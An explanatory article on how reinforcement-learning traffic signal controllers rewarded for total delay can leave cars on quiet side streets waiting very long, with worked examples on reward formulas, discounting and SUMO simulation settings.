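# Why learned traffic signals that minimise total delay can neglect quiet approaches

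## How a traffic signal shares out green time, and how a controller learns to do it

A traffic signal divides the time at an intersection among streams of vehicles that cannot cross it at the same time. Suppose a car on a quiet side street stops at red while a busy main road has green. The car can leave only after the signal stops the main road, which delays the drivers there. Every method of signal control needs a way to decide when to make that switch. In most signals today, an engineer has set a rule in advance that gives the side street green after a certain number of seconds.

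Researchers have also built controllers that learn when to change the lights through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and learns to favour the actions that lead to the most reward over time. Schneider's *Deep Q-Learning in Traffic Signal Control* dates the first such proposal to 1994 and the field's rapid growth to the years after 2015, when deep neural networks made larger problems manageable. Designers usually reward the controller for reducing total delay, the time lost at the intersection summed over all vehicles. One car adds little to that sum, so a controller trained to reduce it can leave a lone car on a side street waiting at red for a very long time.

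### Movements, phases and lost time

An approach is one road leading into the intersection. A movement is one stream of traffic through it, such as the left turn from the north. A phase is a set of movements that do not conflict and get green together. At a typical four-way intersection where right-turning cars may go on red, eight movements need a signal. *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) lists eight ways of pairing them into phases. Many designs use only four phases, one for through traffic and one for left turns on each of the two crossing roads.

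When a phase turns green, vehicles leave the queue at a fairly steady rate, called the saturation flow. The National Academies' *Reliability and Quality of Service Evaluation Methods for Rural Highways* (2024) uses a base value of 1,750 cars per hour per lane for areas with fewer than 250,000 people, or about one car every two seconds. The first drivers take longer because they have to react and accelerate. The National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual* (2015) therefore allows 3 seconds for the start and 2 seconds for each vehicle, so a queue of *n* vehicles in one lane needs 3 + 2*n* seconds of green, or 5 seconds for one car and 13 for five.

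Time is also lost at the end of a phase. Yellow lasts 3 to 6 seconds, and many signals then hold the next phase for another second or two. Lost time is the part of each change when no vehicle can use the intersection. Because of it, a signal cannot simply switch to whoever arrives. To give one car its 5 seconds, the signal has to clear the main road, serve the car, clear the side street and then wait for the main-road queue to get moving again.

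Two settings limit how long a green can last. Minimum green is the shortest time a phase must stay green once it starts; if it is too short, it surprises drivers and raises the risk of rear-end crashes. Maximum green caps a phase while somebody else is waiting. The *Signal Timing Manual* gives these typical values, where an arterial is a main through road:

| Phase | Minimum green (s) | Maximum green (s) |
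|---|---|---|
| Through, major arterial above 40 mph | 10–15 | 50–70 |
| Through, major arterial at 40 mph or less | 7–15 | 40–60 |
| Through, minor arterial | 4–10 | 30–50 |
| Through, collector, local street or driveway | 2–10 | 20–40 |
| Left turn, any road | 2–5 | 15–30 |

Engineers judge the result mainly by delay per vehicle. The grades in NCHRP's *Signalized Intersection Analysis Methodology*, from a US highway research programme, run from A, for an average of 10 seconds or less, to F, for more than 80. For a signal that repeats the same cycle, and for cars that arrive at random, the main part of the average delay is

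d = 0.5 · C · (1 − g/C)² / (1 − X · g/C)

where C is the length of the cycle, g is the movement's green time and X (at most 1 here) is the share of its capacity in use. Take a side street with hardly any traffic and 20 seconds of green in a 100-second cycle. The formula gives an average delay of about 32 seconds, a grade of C, and nobody at the front of the queue waits longer than the 80 seconds of red. Both figures depend on the green coming back every 100 seconds.

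### How conventional signals guarantee a turn

Fixed-time plans repeat a set cycle in which every phase has a place. Wei and colleagues describe the best-known way of calculating one, Webster's method. With its two adjustment factors set to one, the cycle length is

C = N · L / (1 − V · h / 3600)

for N phases that each lose L seconds, a gap of h seconds between discharging cars, and a total V of the hourly volumes in the busiest lane of each phase. Four phases, 4 seconds lost in each, a 2-second gap and 1,350 vehicles give a cycle of 64 seconds, 48 of them green. The method then splits the green in proportion to volume. A side street with 50 of the 1,350 vehicles would get 1.8 seconds, which the minimum green raises to something a driver can use.

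Under steady traffic, Webster's method minimises the total travel time of all vehicles, which is close to the goal of many learned controllers. That goal does not protect the quiet street, which still gets a green every cycle only because the method must divide time among all the phases and cannot drop one.

Actuated signals respond to detectors in or above the road instead of following a fixed cycle. When the car on the side street reaches a detector, the controller registers a call, which the *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, an older US Federal Highway Administration handbook, defines as an indication that a vehicle or pedestrian is awaiting service from a particular phase. Semi-actuated signals have detectors only on the minor movements and keep the main road green until a call comes in. Fully actuated signals have detectors on every approach. Oregon's transport department has converted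 effectively all of its semi-actuated intersections to fully actuated ones, according to its *Analysis Procedures Manual* (2025).

The call starts a timer. The main-road green then ends when a long enough gap opens in the traffic, or at the latest when the timer reaches the maximum, so the wait is limited. Suppose the car arrives just after its own phase has finished, and the three other phases all run to their maximum. With 60 seconds for the main road, 20 for each of two left-turn phases and 5 for each change, the car gets its green after 115 seconds. A pedestrian crossing can extend a phase past its maximum, but only by the time needed to finish crossing.

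The guarantee covers only the vehicles that the detectors pick up. If the only detector is some way back from the stop line, a car that has passed it can get stuck between the detector and the line, unless the controller is set to hold each call until it has served the phase. Broken detectors usually place a call continuously, so the street gets a green every cycle even when it is empty.

Larger cities often run adaptive systems, which adjust signal timings using detector data from across a network. Two widely used systems are SCATS (Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System) and SCOOT (Split Cycle Offset Optimization Technique). They change the length of the cycle and the split, which is each phase's share of the cycle. They can shrink the share of a phase with waiting traffic, but that phase keeps its place in the cycle, and the controller at the intersection still applies settings such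 as minimum green.

Conventional control gives the side street a green light within a known time, but it does not make waiting equal. The National Academies note in the same manual that giving priority to smooth flow on an arterial might mean more delay for drivers on minor streets and for pedestrians crossing the arterial.

### How a controller learns

A learned controller replaces some or all of these rules with a policy, a function that takes the current state of the traffic and returns an action. *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (Alsaqabi, 2026) describes one built for a four-way intersection in Kuwait, where a road with four lanes in each direction meets a road with two. The controller receives the number of halted vehicles in each lane, their accumulated waiting time, the current green phase and how long that phase has been green. It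 sets only the length of each green, between 15 and 60 seconds, and the order of the four phases is fixed.

After each decision the controller receives the reward

r = 0.3 · N − 0.3 · Q − 0.3 · W/10

where N is the number of vehicles that got through, Q the number in queues and W their cumulative waiting time, with Q and W averaged over the lanes. If 20 vehicles got through while the average lane held 3 halted vehicles with 60 seconds of waiting between them, the reward is 6 − 0.9 − 1.8 = 3.3. The formula works on totals, so it makes no difference to the reward which lane the waiting vehicles stand in.

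Training aims at the sum of all future rewards, with later ones scaled down. The discount factor γ, a number below one, does the scaling:

r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

Alsaqabi uses a discount factor of 0.995, so a reward 100 decisions away counts for 61 percent of its full value, and one about 138 decisions away counts for half. The time covered by those 138 decisions depends on how often the controller decides. It is about 76 minutes if the controller decides once per 30-second green and 3-second yellow, but under 12 minutes if it decides every 5 seconds.

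The controller learns in a simulator, since trial and error at a real intersection would delay real drivers. Alsaqabi used SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility), which moves each vehicle individually, with time steps of one second. Each training episode covered 24 hours of traffic based on roadside counts, and training ran for 500,000 steps. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation made small, repeated changes to the policy so that choices followed by more reward than expected became more likely. Alsaqabi then froze the policy and tested it, and it cut average delay by 46 percent compared with a fixed-time plan.

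### Cyclic and acyclic control

Alsaqabi's cyclic controller serves the phases in a fixed order and learns only how long each should last. Its settings limit the side street's red to 189 seconds, because each of the three other phases lasts at most 60 seconds plus 3 seconds of yellow. The side street then gets at least 15 seconds of green, enough for six cars in a lane. These limits would hold even if the reward were badly chosen or the training had failed.

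Every few seconds, an acyclic controller either keeps the current phase or switches to any other. This can make it more efficient, because it can return to a crowded phase without first running all the others. Most of the evidence comparing acyclic and cyclic control comes from max-pressure control, a hand-written rule that favours phases with long queues and room downstream. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) finds that acyclic versions generally operate more efficiently than cyclic ones but, without a set sequence, don't guarantee a minimum service time for phases with low demand.

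The same holds for a learned controller, because removing the sequence removes the guarantee, whatever method then picks the phase. Designers of acyclic controllers normally keep the minimum green and the yellow, but these apply only once a green has begun. A waiting car is now one of the controller's observations rather than a call that the signal must serve. A fully trained policy gives the side street green only when doing so has a higher expected discounted reward than every alternative. If the main road is busy enough that this never happens, the side street never gets a green. Unless the designers add a separate rule, such as a limit on red time, service to a quiet movement depends on the reward alone.

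### Misspecified objectives and grades of starvation

A misspecified objective is a reward that, when maximised, leads to behaviour its designers did not want. This differs from a failure of training, such as stopping too soon, which more practice may fix. If ignoring the side street earns the most reward, a controller will ignore it more reliably the more it trains. Whether an objective is misspecified depends on what the designers wanted, which the reward itself does not contain.

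Starvation occurs when a movement with vehicles waiting repeatedly gets no green, or too little, for far longer than other movements do. It comes in three grades.

In the most severe case, the movement is never served. The head-of-line wait, which is how long the first vehicle in the queue has been waiting, keeps growing as long as the traffic pattern lasts. The queue shortens only if the traffic changes or a driver gives up and turns right on red.

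In the middle grade, the movement gets a green light, but only after very long waits. The first car may wait ten minutes while drivers on other approaches wait one.

In the mildest grade of starvation, a movement is served somewhat worse than others, with an average delay of, say, 50 seconds where the main road has 15. Conventional signals produce differences of this size every day. Engineers generally accept them to keep a main road moving, and many people would not call them starvation.

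The two severe grades are easy to confuse. If the side street gets no green in an hour-long simulation, the controller may never serve it, or may serve it every 90 minutes. Telling these apart takes a longer run or an analysis of what the policy does as the wait grows.

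## What a total-delay reward counts and what it leaves out

A learning controller needs a reward after every decision, but a driver's total wait is known only once the car has left the intersection. *Back to Basics* (2021), a paper on deep reinforcement learning for traffic signals, points out that average travel time is available only at the end of a simulation run, so it gives little guidance about any single decision. Designers therefore reward something they can measure at each step. In the survey by Wei and colleagues, 26 studies used queue length in the reward and 10 used waiting time. Queue length counts the vehicles waiting and does not measure time, but a controller that keeps it low also keeps total delay low.

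### Why counting cars measures delay

Suppose one car waits at a red light for three seconds and another joins it for the last two. The number of waiting cars in each second is 1, 2 and 2, which adds up to 5. The two waits also add up to 5 seconds.

Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, prove this for any number of vehicles. Let e(i, t) be 1 if vehicle i is waiting in second t, and 0 if it is moving, has not arrived or has already left. Adding e over all vehicles in one second gives the queue Q in that second. Adding it over all seconds for one vehicle gives that vehicle's wait D. The grand total is the same in either order:

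Σₜ Qₜ = Σₜ Σᵢ e(i, t) = Σᵢ Dᵢ

A controller that receives −Q every second therefore collects, over the whole run, minus the total waiting time. Average travel time follows from the same sum:

T = τ · q / N + l/μ

where τ is the length of the period, q the average queue over that period, N the number of vehicles, l the length of the road and μ the speed of unobstructed traffic. If 240 vehicles pass in 600 seconds and the average queue is 8, each vehicle waits 20 seconds on average. The signal cannot change N or l/μ, so the policy with the shortest average queue also has the shortest average travel time.

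The proof covers a fixed set of vehicles until the last one has left. It also treats every vehicle as either waiting or moving freely, which ignores the time lost in braking and accelerating. Finally, it sets the discount factor to one, whereas real controllers use a lower value. *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* (Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues, 2020) used 0.8 for a controller that extends the green by 0.6 seconds at a time. With that factor, a second of waiting ten extensions ahead counts for 11 percent of its full value. Discounting gives later waiting less weight, but it applies equally to every vehicle waiting at that later moment.

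### Every vehicle-second costs the same

A movement's influence on this sum is proportional to the length of its queue. A left turn with one waiting car adds 1 to the total each second, while a main road with 20 waiting cars adds 20. The left turn gains influence only if more cars join its queue.

A total-delay reward gives every second of waiting the same weight, however long the car has already waited. A car's first minute at red adds 60 vehicle-seconds to the total, and so does its third. One car that waits three minutes adds 180 vehicle-seconds, the same as 18 cars that wait ten seconds each. Raeis and Leon-Garcia (2021) make this objection to queue-based rewards in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control*. They write that such rewards can minimise total waiting but can also produce intolerably long waits for some vehicles, because the reward does not account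 for how long each vehicle has already waited.

Zheng and colleagues did not even give their controller that information. It observed the number of vehicles in each lane and the current phase, which they argued fully describe the traffic in a simplified system. Their argument is sound if the goal is to minimise total delay, because no signal change can recover time a car has already lost. Giving a lone car a green light therefore saves no more time after it has waited three minutes than after ten seconds, and whether doing so would ever reduce total delay depends on the traffic on the main road.

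### Other ways to write the reward

Cabrejas Egea and colleagues compared twelve reward formulas in a simulation of a junction in Greater Manchester, where rewards based on average speed gave the shortest average waits. Several formulas have similar names but penalise long waits very differently.

The closest relative of queue length is speed-based delay. Ducrocq and Farhi (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Q-Learning for Intelligent Traffic Signal Control with Partial Detection*, derive it from the difference between a vehicle's actual travel time and its travel time at the speed limit. In each second, a vehicle with speed v on a road with speed limit v_max loses

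1 − v/v_max

seconds. A standing car loses a full second and a car at half the limit loses half a second, so the formula includes the braking and accelerating that a queue count leaves out. Ducrocq and Farhi's own reward squares the speed ratio to encourage fairness, but a standing car still costs exactly one per second, however long it has stood.

Waiting time can enter the reward in two ways. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues penalise the waiting that vehicles have added since the last action, which again amounts to 1 per vehicle-second. Other designs penalise each vehicle's whole wait so far at every step. A car then adds 1 to the penalty in its first second and 180 in its 180th. Its first minute adds 1,830 in total and its third adds 9,030, because the sum grows roughly with the square of the wait. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*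 (2026) probably uses this second design. Its reward divides each vehicle's delay by the largest delay expected at the intersection, which makes most sense if the delay is a running total. So a reward described as penalising delay may weight a car's third minute of waiting about five times as heavily as its first, or weight the two equally.

### Rewards for a change in waiting time

Many current systems reward the change in accumulated waiting time. Let W be the waiting time so far of all vehicles now on the approaches, added together. The base reward in *Vision-Based Density Estimation for Adaptive Traffic Control* (2026), to which its full design adds terms for fairness and coordination, is

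r = −(Wₜ₊₁ − Wₜ)

*Guidelines for Action Space Definition in Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems* (Treca, Garbiso and Barth, 2020) used the same difference. SUMO-RL, a software package for training signal controllers in the SUMO simulator, also uses this difference by default (*Reward*, SUMO-RL documentation), as does a SUMO training environment from the AI company Hugging Face (*OpenEnv documentation*).

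While a car waits, W rises by one each second, so the controller loses one point per second, as it would under a queue reward. When the car leaves, its whole wait drops out of W and the controller regains those points. Releasing a car that has waited three minutes adds 180 points at once. With no discounting, the losses and gains cancel, and the rewards for the whole run add up to W at the start minus W at the end, so only the vehicles still there at the end would matter.

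With a discount factor γ below one, the refund comes later than the charges and is worth less. Rearranging the discounted sum gives

W₀ − (1 − γ) · (W₁ + γW₂ + γ²W₃ + …)

The controller cannot change W₀, so it does best by keeping later values of W low. A car that has waited three minutes adds 180 to W, while a new arrival adds almost nothing. If the simulator keeps accurate waiting times, this reward gives more weight to the long-waiting car than a queue reward does. The choice of reward can affect results a great deal. *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control* (2026) reports a wait of 4.4 seconds with a change-in-waiting reward and 320.1 seconds with a waiting-time reward.

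Cabrejas Egea and colleagues also tested a reward for the change in time lost, calculated by subtracting the time vehicles lost in the latest interval from the time they lost in the previous one. A car that stands still through two intervals of equal length loses the same amount of time in both, so its continued waiting does not lower the reward. The same is true of a standing queue of any size.

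### Throughput, average speed and mixed rewards

A throughput reward gives one point for each vehicle that clears the intersection. It doesn't penalise waiting directly. If the controller holds a car for three minutes, it receives the point three minutes later, reduced only by the discount factor. Even a car that never gets through lowers the total by just one point. Wei and colleagues note that high throughput helps to reduce travel time, especially when the network is congested. In light traffic, almost any signal plan eventually lets everyone through, so a throughput reward gives the controller little reason to let them through soon.

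Average speed is the mean of v/v_max over the n vehicles near the intersection. One stopped car lowers that mean by 1/n, so it affects the reward less as other traffic gets heavier. If 19 other cars are driving at the limit, the stopped car lowers the reward from 1 to 0.95. If it is the only car, the reward falls to 0.

Some designers scale or square these quantities. Dividing waiting time by an estimate of demand reduces the penalty when the intersection is busy, but it does so by the same factor for every vehicle, so their relative influence stays the same. Squaring the total queue makes each extra car add more to the penalty when many others are waiting. With 20 cars already waiting, the 21st raises the penalty from 400 to 441, whether it is on the main road or alone on a side street.

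Many rewards combine several measures. According to the literature review in *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026), five recent studies combine queue length with vehicle waiting time, the second most popular design. Some rewards include six indicators. Wei and colleagues warn that there is no principled way to choose the weights, and that small differences in weights can lead to dramatically different results. Changing the weights also does not help a long-waiting car if each part of the reward penalises every vehicle-second equally.

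A mixed reward can even stop increasing the penalty for waiting after a certain point. *Adaptive traffic signal control optimization using a novel road partition* (2026) combines waiting time, speed and fuel use in its reward. It divides the waiting time by 200 seconds and caps the result at 1, so the waiting penalty is 0.9 at 180 seconds and 1 for any wait of 200 seconds or more.

### Max-pressure as a rule and as a reward

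Max-pressure control began as a hand-written rule for data networks, and traffic researchers adapted it to signals. Al Asif and colleagues describe three steps. For each movement, the controller takes the number of vehicles upstream and subtracts the number on the road they are about to enter, weighted by the share that will make each turn there. This gives the movement's weight w. The controller then computes a pressure for each phase,

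P = Σ c · w

where c is the saturation flow of each movement in the phase, and gives green to the phase with the highest pressure.

Suppose the main-road phase serves two movements with 6 and 4 waiting cars, and each leads to a road where 2 cars are waiting. A side street has one waiting car and an empty road ahead. If every movement discharges half a car per second, the main road's pressure is 0.5 × (4 + 2) = 3 and the side street's is 0.5, so the main road gets the green. Once its queue has gone, its pressure falls below 0.5 and the side street gets a turn. But if the controller also counts moving vehicles, as the definition in Wei and colleagues' survey does, a steady stream on the main road can keep its pressure above 0.5 even when no cars are waiting there, so the side street may keep waiting.

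The main attraction of max-pressure is a proof that it keeps the long-run average number of queued vehicles finite whenever some signal plan could serve the demand with capacity to spare. The proof assumes that queues take up no road space, so a full road never blocks the intersection behind it. More importantly for a quiet movement, the guarantee applies to the total queue, which stays finite even with a car that never gets a green, because that car adds only one to the total. Al Asif and colleagues call the vehicle count a "snapshot" and note that it does not reflect the delay vehicles have experienced.

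Learned controllers can use pressure as a reward. In a version described by Wei and colleagues, the controller learns to keep the sum of every movement's absolute pressure low. One waiting car with an empty road ahead has a pressure of 1. If one vehicle is already on that road, the pressure is 1 − 1 = 0, and the waiting car adds nothing to the sum. If two vehicles are there, the absolute pressure is 1, and letting the car through would raise it to 3 until the road ahead clears. At a single intersection where departing traffic clears quickly, the road ahead is nearly always empty, so a pressure reward works much like a queue reward.

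The table below shows the penalty for one car under each reward, if the controller decides once per second and nothing else changes. L is the total time all vehicles lose in one second, and "in" and "out" are the vehicle counts before and after the intersection.

| Reward | Formula | Cost of 1st second | Cost of 180th second | Gain when the car leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue length | −Q | 1 | 1 | 0 |
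| Squared queue, 20 others waiting | −Q² | 41 | 41 | 0 |
| Speed-based delay | −Σ(1 − v/v_max) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Waiting added since last decision | −Σ(added wait) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Whole wait, charged at every step | −Σ(wait so far) | 1 | 180 | 0 |
| Change in accumulated waiting | Wₜ − Wₜ₊₁ | 1 | 1 | 180 |
| Change in time lost | Lₜ₋₁ − Lₜ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Throughput | vehicles cleared | 0 | 0 | 1 |
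| Average speed, n vehicles | (1/n) · Σ(v/v_max) | 1/n | 1/n | 0 |
| Pressure, road ahead empty | −Σ abs(in − out) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A gain of 0 means that the charge simply stops.

### Cars that the controller cannot see

All these figures assume that every car is counted, which at a real intersection depends on the equipment. Wei and colleagues point out that loop sensors, which are wire coils under the road, give only partial information because they respond only when a vehicle passes over them. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues note that loops are enough for a queue-length reward, but a reward based on individual waiting times needs hardware that can recognise individual vehicles.

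Some newer controllers rely on connected vehicles, which transmit their position and speed by radio. Ducrocq and Farhi trained such a controller in SUMO. Its reward counted every vehicle, since the simulator tracks them all, but its observations included only connected vehicles within a certain distance of the stop line. If the only car on a side street was unconnected, it made the reward worse, but the controller's observations of that street were the same as if it were empty.

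Detecting only connected vehicles affects quiet movements most. Ducrocq and Farhi cite research in which signals improved traffic for everyone with as few as 20 percent of vehicles connected. If each vehicle has a 20 percent chance of being connected, the controller has about a 99 percent chance of detecting at least one car in a queue of 20, but a 49 percent chance in a queue of three and a 20 percent chance with a lone car. Al Asif and colleagues report that a version of max-pressure that uses connected vehicles performed worse when the share of such vehicles was very low or varied widely between roads.

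A long queue can also exceed what the controller can count. SUMO-RL describes each lane by the number of queued vehicles divided by the lane's capacity, according to a copy of its readme on Ecosyste.ms. This ratio stops rising when the lane is full. If a side street's lane has room for eight cars and the reward counts only that lane, the street adds at most 8 to the penalty each second, even with 30 cars trying to get through.

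### Waiting times that reset or stop

Simulators record each vehicle's waiting time. Some studies in Wei and colleagues' survey measure it from when the vehicle last moved, and others from when it entered the road network.

SUMO's *Command 0xa4* page defines the two measures SUMO offers. One, "waiting time", is how long a vehicle has been standing without interruption. If a car stands for 170 seconds and then creeps forward one place, its waiting time resets to zero. A change-in-waiting reward based on this measure then gives the controller 170 points, although the car is still at the red light.

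"Accumulated waiting time" continues through such movements, but by default it covers only the last 100 seconds. For a car that stands still, it rises to 100 and stays there. The change from one step to the next is then zero, so a reward based on that change no longer penalises keeping the car at red. A reward that subtracts the whole wait at every step would keep subtracting 100, even if the car had waited 180 or 1,000 seconds. Designers can avoid both problems by setting a longer memory.

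By default, SUMO also treats the first vehicle in line at an intersection as gridlocked once it has stood for 300 seconds. It then removes the vehicle and places it on the next free road along its route, which is called teleporting. In *Teleport and traffic lights*, a reply on the SUMO mailing list, Mirko confirms that no option exempts time spent waiting at a red light. Designers can turn teleporting off by setting a negative time limit.

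By default, SUMO removes, or "teleports", a car that has been stuck at the head of a queue for 300 seconds. A movement that never gets a green therefore still loses about one car per lane every five minutes. Those cars no longer count towards the queue or the reward, and the head-of-line wait never goes much beyond 300 seconds, so a longer simulation would not reveal that the controller never serves the movement. Researchers who want to measure severe starvation in SUMO have to disable teleporting or check how many vehicles it moved.

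### Vehicles missing from the results

A queue can also grow back to the edge of the simulated network, where new vehicles must wait outside until there is room. They are not in any lane, so a reward based on lane counts does not count them. SUMO's *TripInfo* page lists two separate measures for each vehicle: "departDelay", the time it spent waiting to enter, and "timeLoss", the time it lost by driving below its ideal speed. A study that reports only time loss omits the wait outside the network.

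SUMO also writes a trip record only when a vehicle reaches its destination, unless the user changes this setting. The averages in its *Statistic Output* cover only vehicles that have arrived. Suppose 1,000 main-road vehicles lose 15 seconds each, and five side-street cars have waited an average of 40 minutes at a red light when the run ends. With teleporting turned off and the other settings at their defaults, the reported average is 15 seconds. Including the five cars raises it to about 27 seconds.

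A queue reward would have penalised the controller for those five cars throughout the run, so the controller could score badly in training and still have a good published average. For a fair comparison of two controllers, SUMO's output guide advises users to include unfinished trips and to count each vehicle's wait to depart as part of its travel time.

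## How a quiet approach comes to be passed over

When the reward penalises total delay, giving a lone side-street car a green ends the penalty for its wait but delays traffic on the main road. If this adds more delay than it saves, the controller earns more reward by keeping the car waiting. K is the total delay, in vehicle-seconds, that stopping the main road once causes to its traffic.

### The cost of stopping the main road

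In an invented example, a busy main road meets a quiet side street. Cars arrive on the main road at a steady rate of λ = 0.8 per second, and a queue there discharges at s = 1 per second, about the saturation flow of two lanes. Serving the side street keeps the main road at red for R = 15 seconds: 4 seconds to change over, a minimum green of 7 seconds and 4 seconds to change back.

During the red, 0.8 × 15 = 12 cars queue on the main road. When the green returns, one car leaves each second while 0.8 join the back, so the queue shrinks by only 0.2 cars per second and takes another 60 seconds to clear. Over those 75 seconds it rises from 0 to 12 and falls back to 0. The average is 6 cars, so the total delay is 6 × 75 = 450 vehicle-seconds. In general,

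K = λR² / (2(1 − λ/s))

*Operation Regimes and Slower-is-Faster-Effect in the Control of Traffic Intersections* (Helbing and Mazloumian, 2009) uses a formula for average delay. Multiplying that delay by the number of cars that arrive in a cycle also gives K.

No main-road driver loses much time. The sixty cars that arrive before the queue clears lose an average of 7.5 seconds each. K is large because so many cars are delayed.

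K also grows with the square of the red time, so the time lost in changing over raises it sharply. If the signal could change over instantly, the red would last 7 seconds and K would be 98 instead of 450. Al Asif and colleagues list this lost time as a difference between traffic signals and the wireless networks for which max-pressure was invented, where switching takes almost no time.

### Why it can pay to wait for a second car

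Cars reach the side street at random, one every 300 seconds on average (a rate μ of 1/300 per second). To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that 15 seconds of red on the main road is enough however many side-street cars are waiting, that the main-road queue always clears before the next interruption, and that a side-street car stops counting as delayed once the controller decides to serve it.

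If the controller serves every car as it arrives, two cars require two interruptions, which add 900 vehicle-seconds of delay. If it holds the first car until the second arrives, it needs only one interruption. The first car then waits 300 seconds on average, so the total delay is 450 + 300 = 750 vehicle-seconds, which is 150 less than serving each car separately.

The same comparison works for larger groups. If the controller serves the side street each time the *n*th car arrives, the average delay added per second is

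μK/n + (n − 1)/2

The first term is the delay caused by each interruption, spread over the time between services, and the second is the average number of cars waiting on the side street. The result is 1.5 for n = 1, 1.25 for n = 2 and 1.5 for n = 3. The best of these rules waits for a second car, and waiting for larger groups increases the delay.

Operations researchers know this as a batch-service problem. Makis (1985), in *Optimal Control Characteristics of a Queueing System with Batch Services*, lists lifts, shuttles and freight trains among its applications. A shuttle operator pays a fixed cost per trip and a waiting cost for each passenger, and has to decide when enough passengers are waiting. Makis cites a proof by Deb and Serfozo that the best policy is a threshold: start a service when the number of waiting customers reaches a certain limit. With no service time and a cost of one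 per waiting car per second, Makis's formula for that limit becomes the smallest n for which

n(n + 1)/2 ≥ μK

Here μK is 1.5, so the limit is two cars.

This rule is much worse than a conventional signal for the first driver, who waits five minutes on average. Because arrivals are random, one wait in twenty exceeds 15 minutes. The second driver gets a green almost at once. On the main road, the average delay per car falls from 1.9 seconds to 0.9. Added up over all the main-road cars, this saving outweighs the long waits of half the side-street drivers, so total delay falls by 17 percent.

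The rule doesn't include the time the first car has already waited, so the calculation is the same after ten minutes as it was at the start. With random arrivals, the next car is no more likely to come soon after a ten-minute gap than after a ten-second one. The expected wait for it is still 300 seconds, and each of those seconds still adds one vehicle-second of delay.

### When a lone car gets a green at once

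Waiting for a second car reduces total delay only if K exceeds the expected wait for that car. With 0.5 main-road cars per second instead of 0.8, K falls to 112.5, far below the expected wait of 300 seconds, and the best rule serves a lone car immediately. If the side street and the 15-second red stay the same, the best rule makes a lone car wait only when main-road traffic exceeds about 0.73 cars per second.

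| Main-road arrivals per second | Time for main queue to clear (s) | K (vehicle-seconds) | Side-street cars needed | Average wait of the first car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 15 | 112.5 | 1 | none |
| 0.70 | 35 | 262.5 | 1 | none |
| 0.80 | 60 | 450 | 2 | 5 minutes |
| 0.90 | 135 | 1,012.5 | 3 | 10 minutes |
| 0.95 | 285 | 2,137.5 | 4 | 15 minutes |

A controller can therefore serve the side street well for most of the day and neglect it at rush hour. A test that uses only moderate traffic would not reveal the problem.

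The first car on a side street can wait longer when the street is busier. If a car comes once every ten minutes on average, holding the first one for the second adds 600 vehicle-seconds of delay and saves only 450, so the controller serves each car at once. If one comes every minute, total delay is lowest when the controller collects four, and the first waits three minutes on average. Under the formula for n, the first car's average wait is at most K seconds, or seven and a half minutes at 0.8 main-road cars per second. This limit depends on a steady flow of side-street cars and on a reward that counts later delay in full.

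The example also assumes that main-road traffic flows steadily, so it overstates the wait at intersections where that traffic has gaps. Cars often arrive in groups released by the previous signal. If the controller can detect a 15-second gap between two groups, it can give a lone car on the quiet approach a green light with almost no delay to anyone else.

Helbing and Mazloumian found the same advantage in waiting when they modelled traffic as a continuous flow. In some conditions, total delay was lowest when the signal kept one road green after its queue had cleared, so that more vehicles could collect on the other road. They call this a "slower-is-faster" effect, because switching later reduces average travel time.

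### Controllers that look only a short way ahead

The rule above counts delay over an unlimited future. A controller that counts only near-term delay can keep the side street waiting much longer.

Helbing and Mazloumian's simplest controller is an extreme case. It sets the length of one green to minimise average delay over that green and the changeovers before and after it. A road gets no green at all if the other road's queue would grow faster than its own could shrink. At the invented intersection, a single-lane side street can release about half a car per second, while the main-road queue grows by 0.8 cars per second during red. The side street would therefore never get a green, however many cars were waiting, even though the traffic uses only 81 percent of the intersection's capacity.

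Helbing and Mazloumian write that in reality "drivers cannot be stopped forever". To avoid this outcome, they suggest an occasional short green, permission to turn on red, or a calculation that covers several phases.

Learned controllers usually look further ahead than one green, but the discount factor reduces the weight of later costs. Suppose the controller decides every 5 seconds and the discount factor is 0.95. A car that waits for ever costs

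5 + 5 × 0.95 + 5 × 0.95² + … = 5/(1 − 0.95) = 100

vehicle-seconds. Discounting also reduces the cost of an interruption, but only from 450 to about 335, because all of it falls within the next 75 seconds. So one car can never cost the controller more than 100, however long it waits, while serving it costs 335.

Two or three waiting cars do not justify a green either, since the penalty for keeping three waiting is at most 300. Makis's formula for discounted costs gives a limit of four cars, so the first car waits for three more to arrive, which takes 15 minutes on average. If a larger group needs a longer green, the penalty for the interruption grows and the limit rises further.

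With a discount factor of 0.99, a single car that waits forever adds 500 to the discounted delay, more than the 424 added by an interruption. The limit stays at two cars, so discounting alone does not delay service. The table compares four discount factors, assuming a decision every 5 seconds. Its last column gives the undiscounted delay that each policy adds per second.

| Discount factor | Cost of one endless wait | Discounted K | Cars needed | Average wait of the first car | Delay per second |
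|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | no limit | 450 | 2 | 5 minutes | 1.25 |
| 0.99 | 500 | 424 | 2 | 5 minutes | 1.25 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 335 | 4 | 15 minutes | 1.88 |
| 0.80 | 25 | 148 | 7 | 30 minutes | 3.21 |

Serving every car immediately adds 1.5 vehicle-seconds of delay per second. The controllers with discount factors of 0.95 and 0.80 add more than that, so their neglect of the side street does not reduce total delay. They reduce delay on the main road now and let more delay build up later, because discounting gives later delay little weight.

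Designers do use low discount factors. *IntelliLight* (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) uses 0.8, with a decision every 5 seconds. The limit of seven cars does not apply to its controller, because the reward also includes waiting time, traffic speed and other measures. One of these is a 5-point penalty for each change of phase, which adds directly to what the controller loses by interrupting a flow of traffic. The same reward subtracts 0.25 points per waiting car, so it would take 20 waiting cars to lose 5 points in one step.

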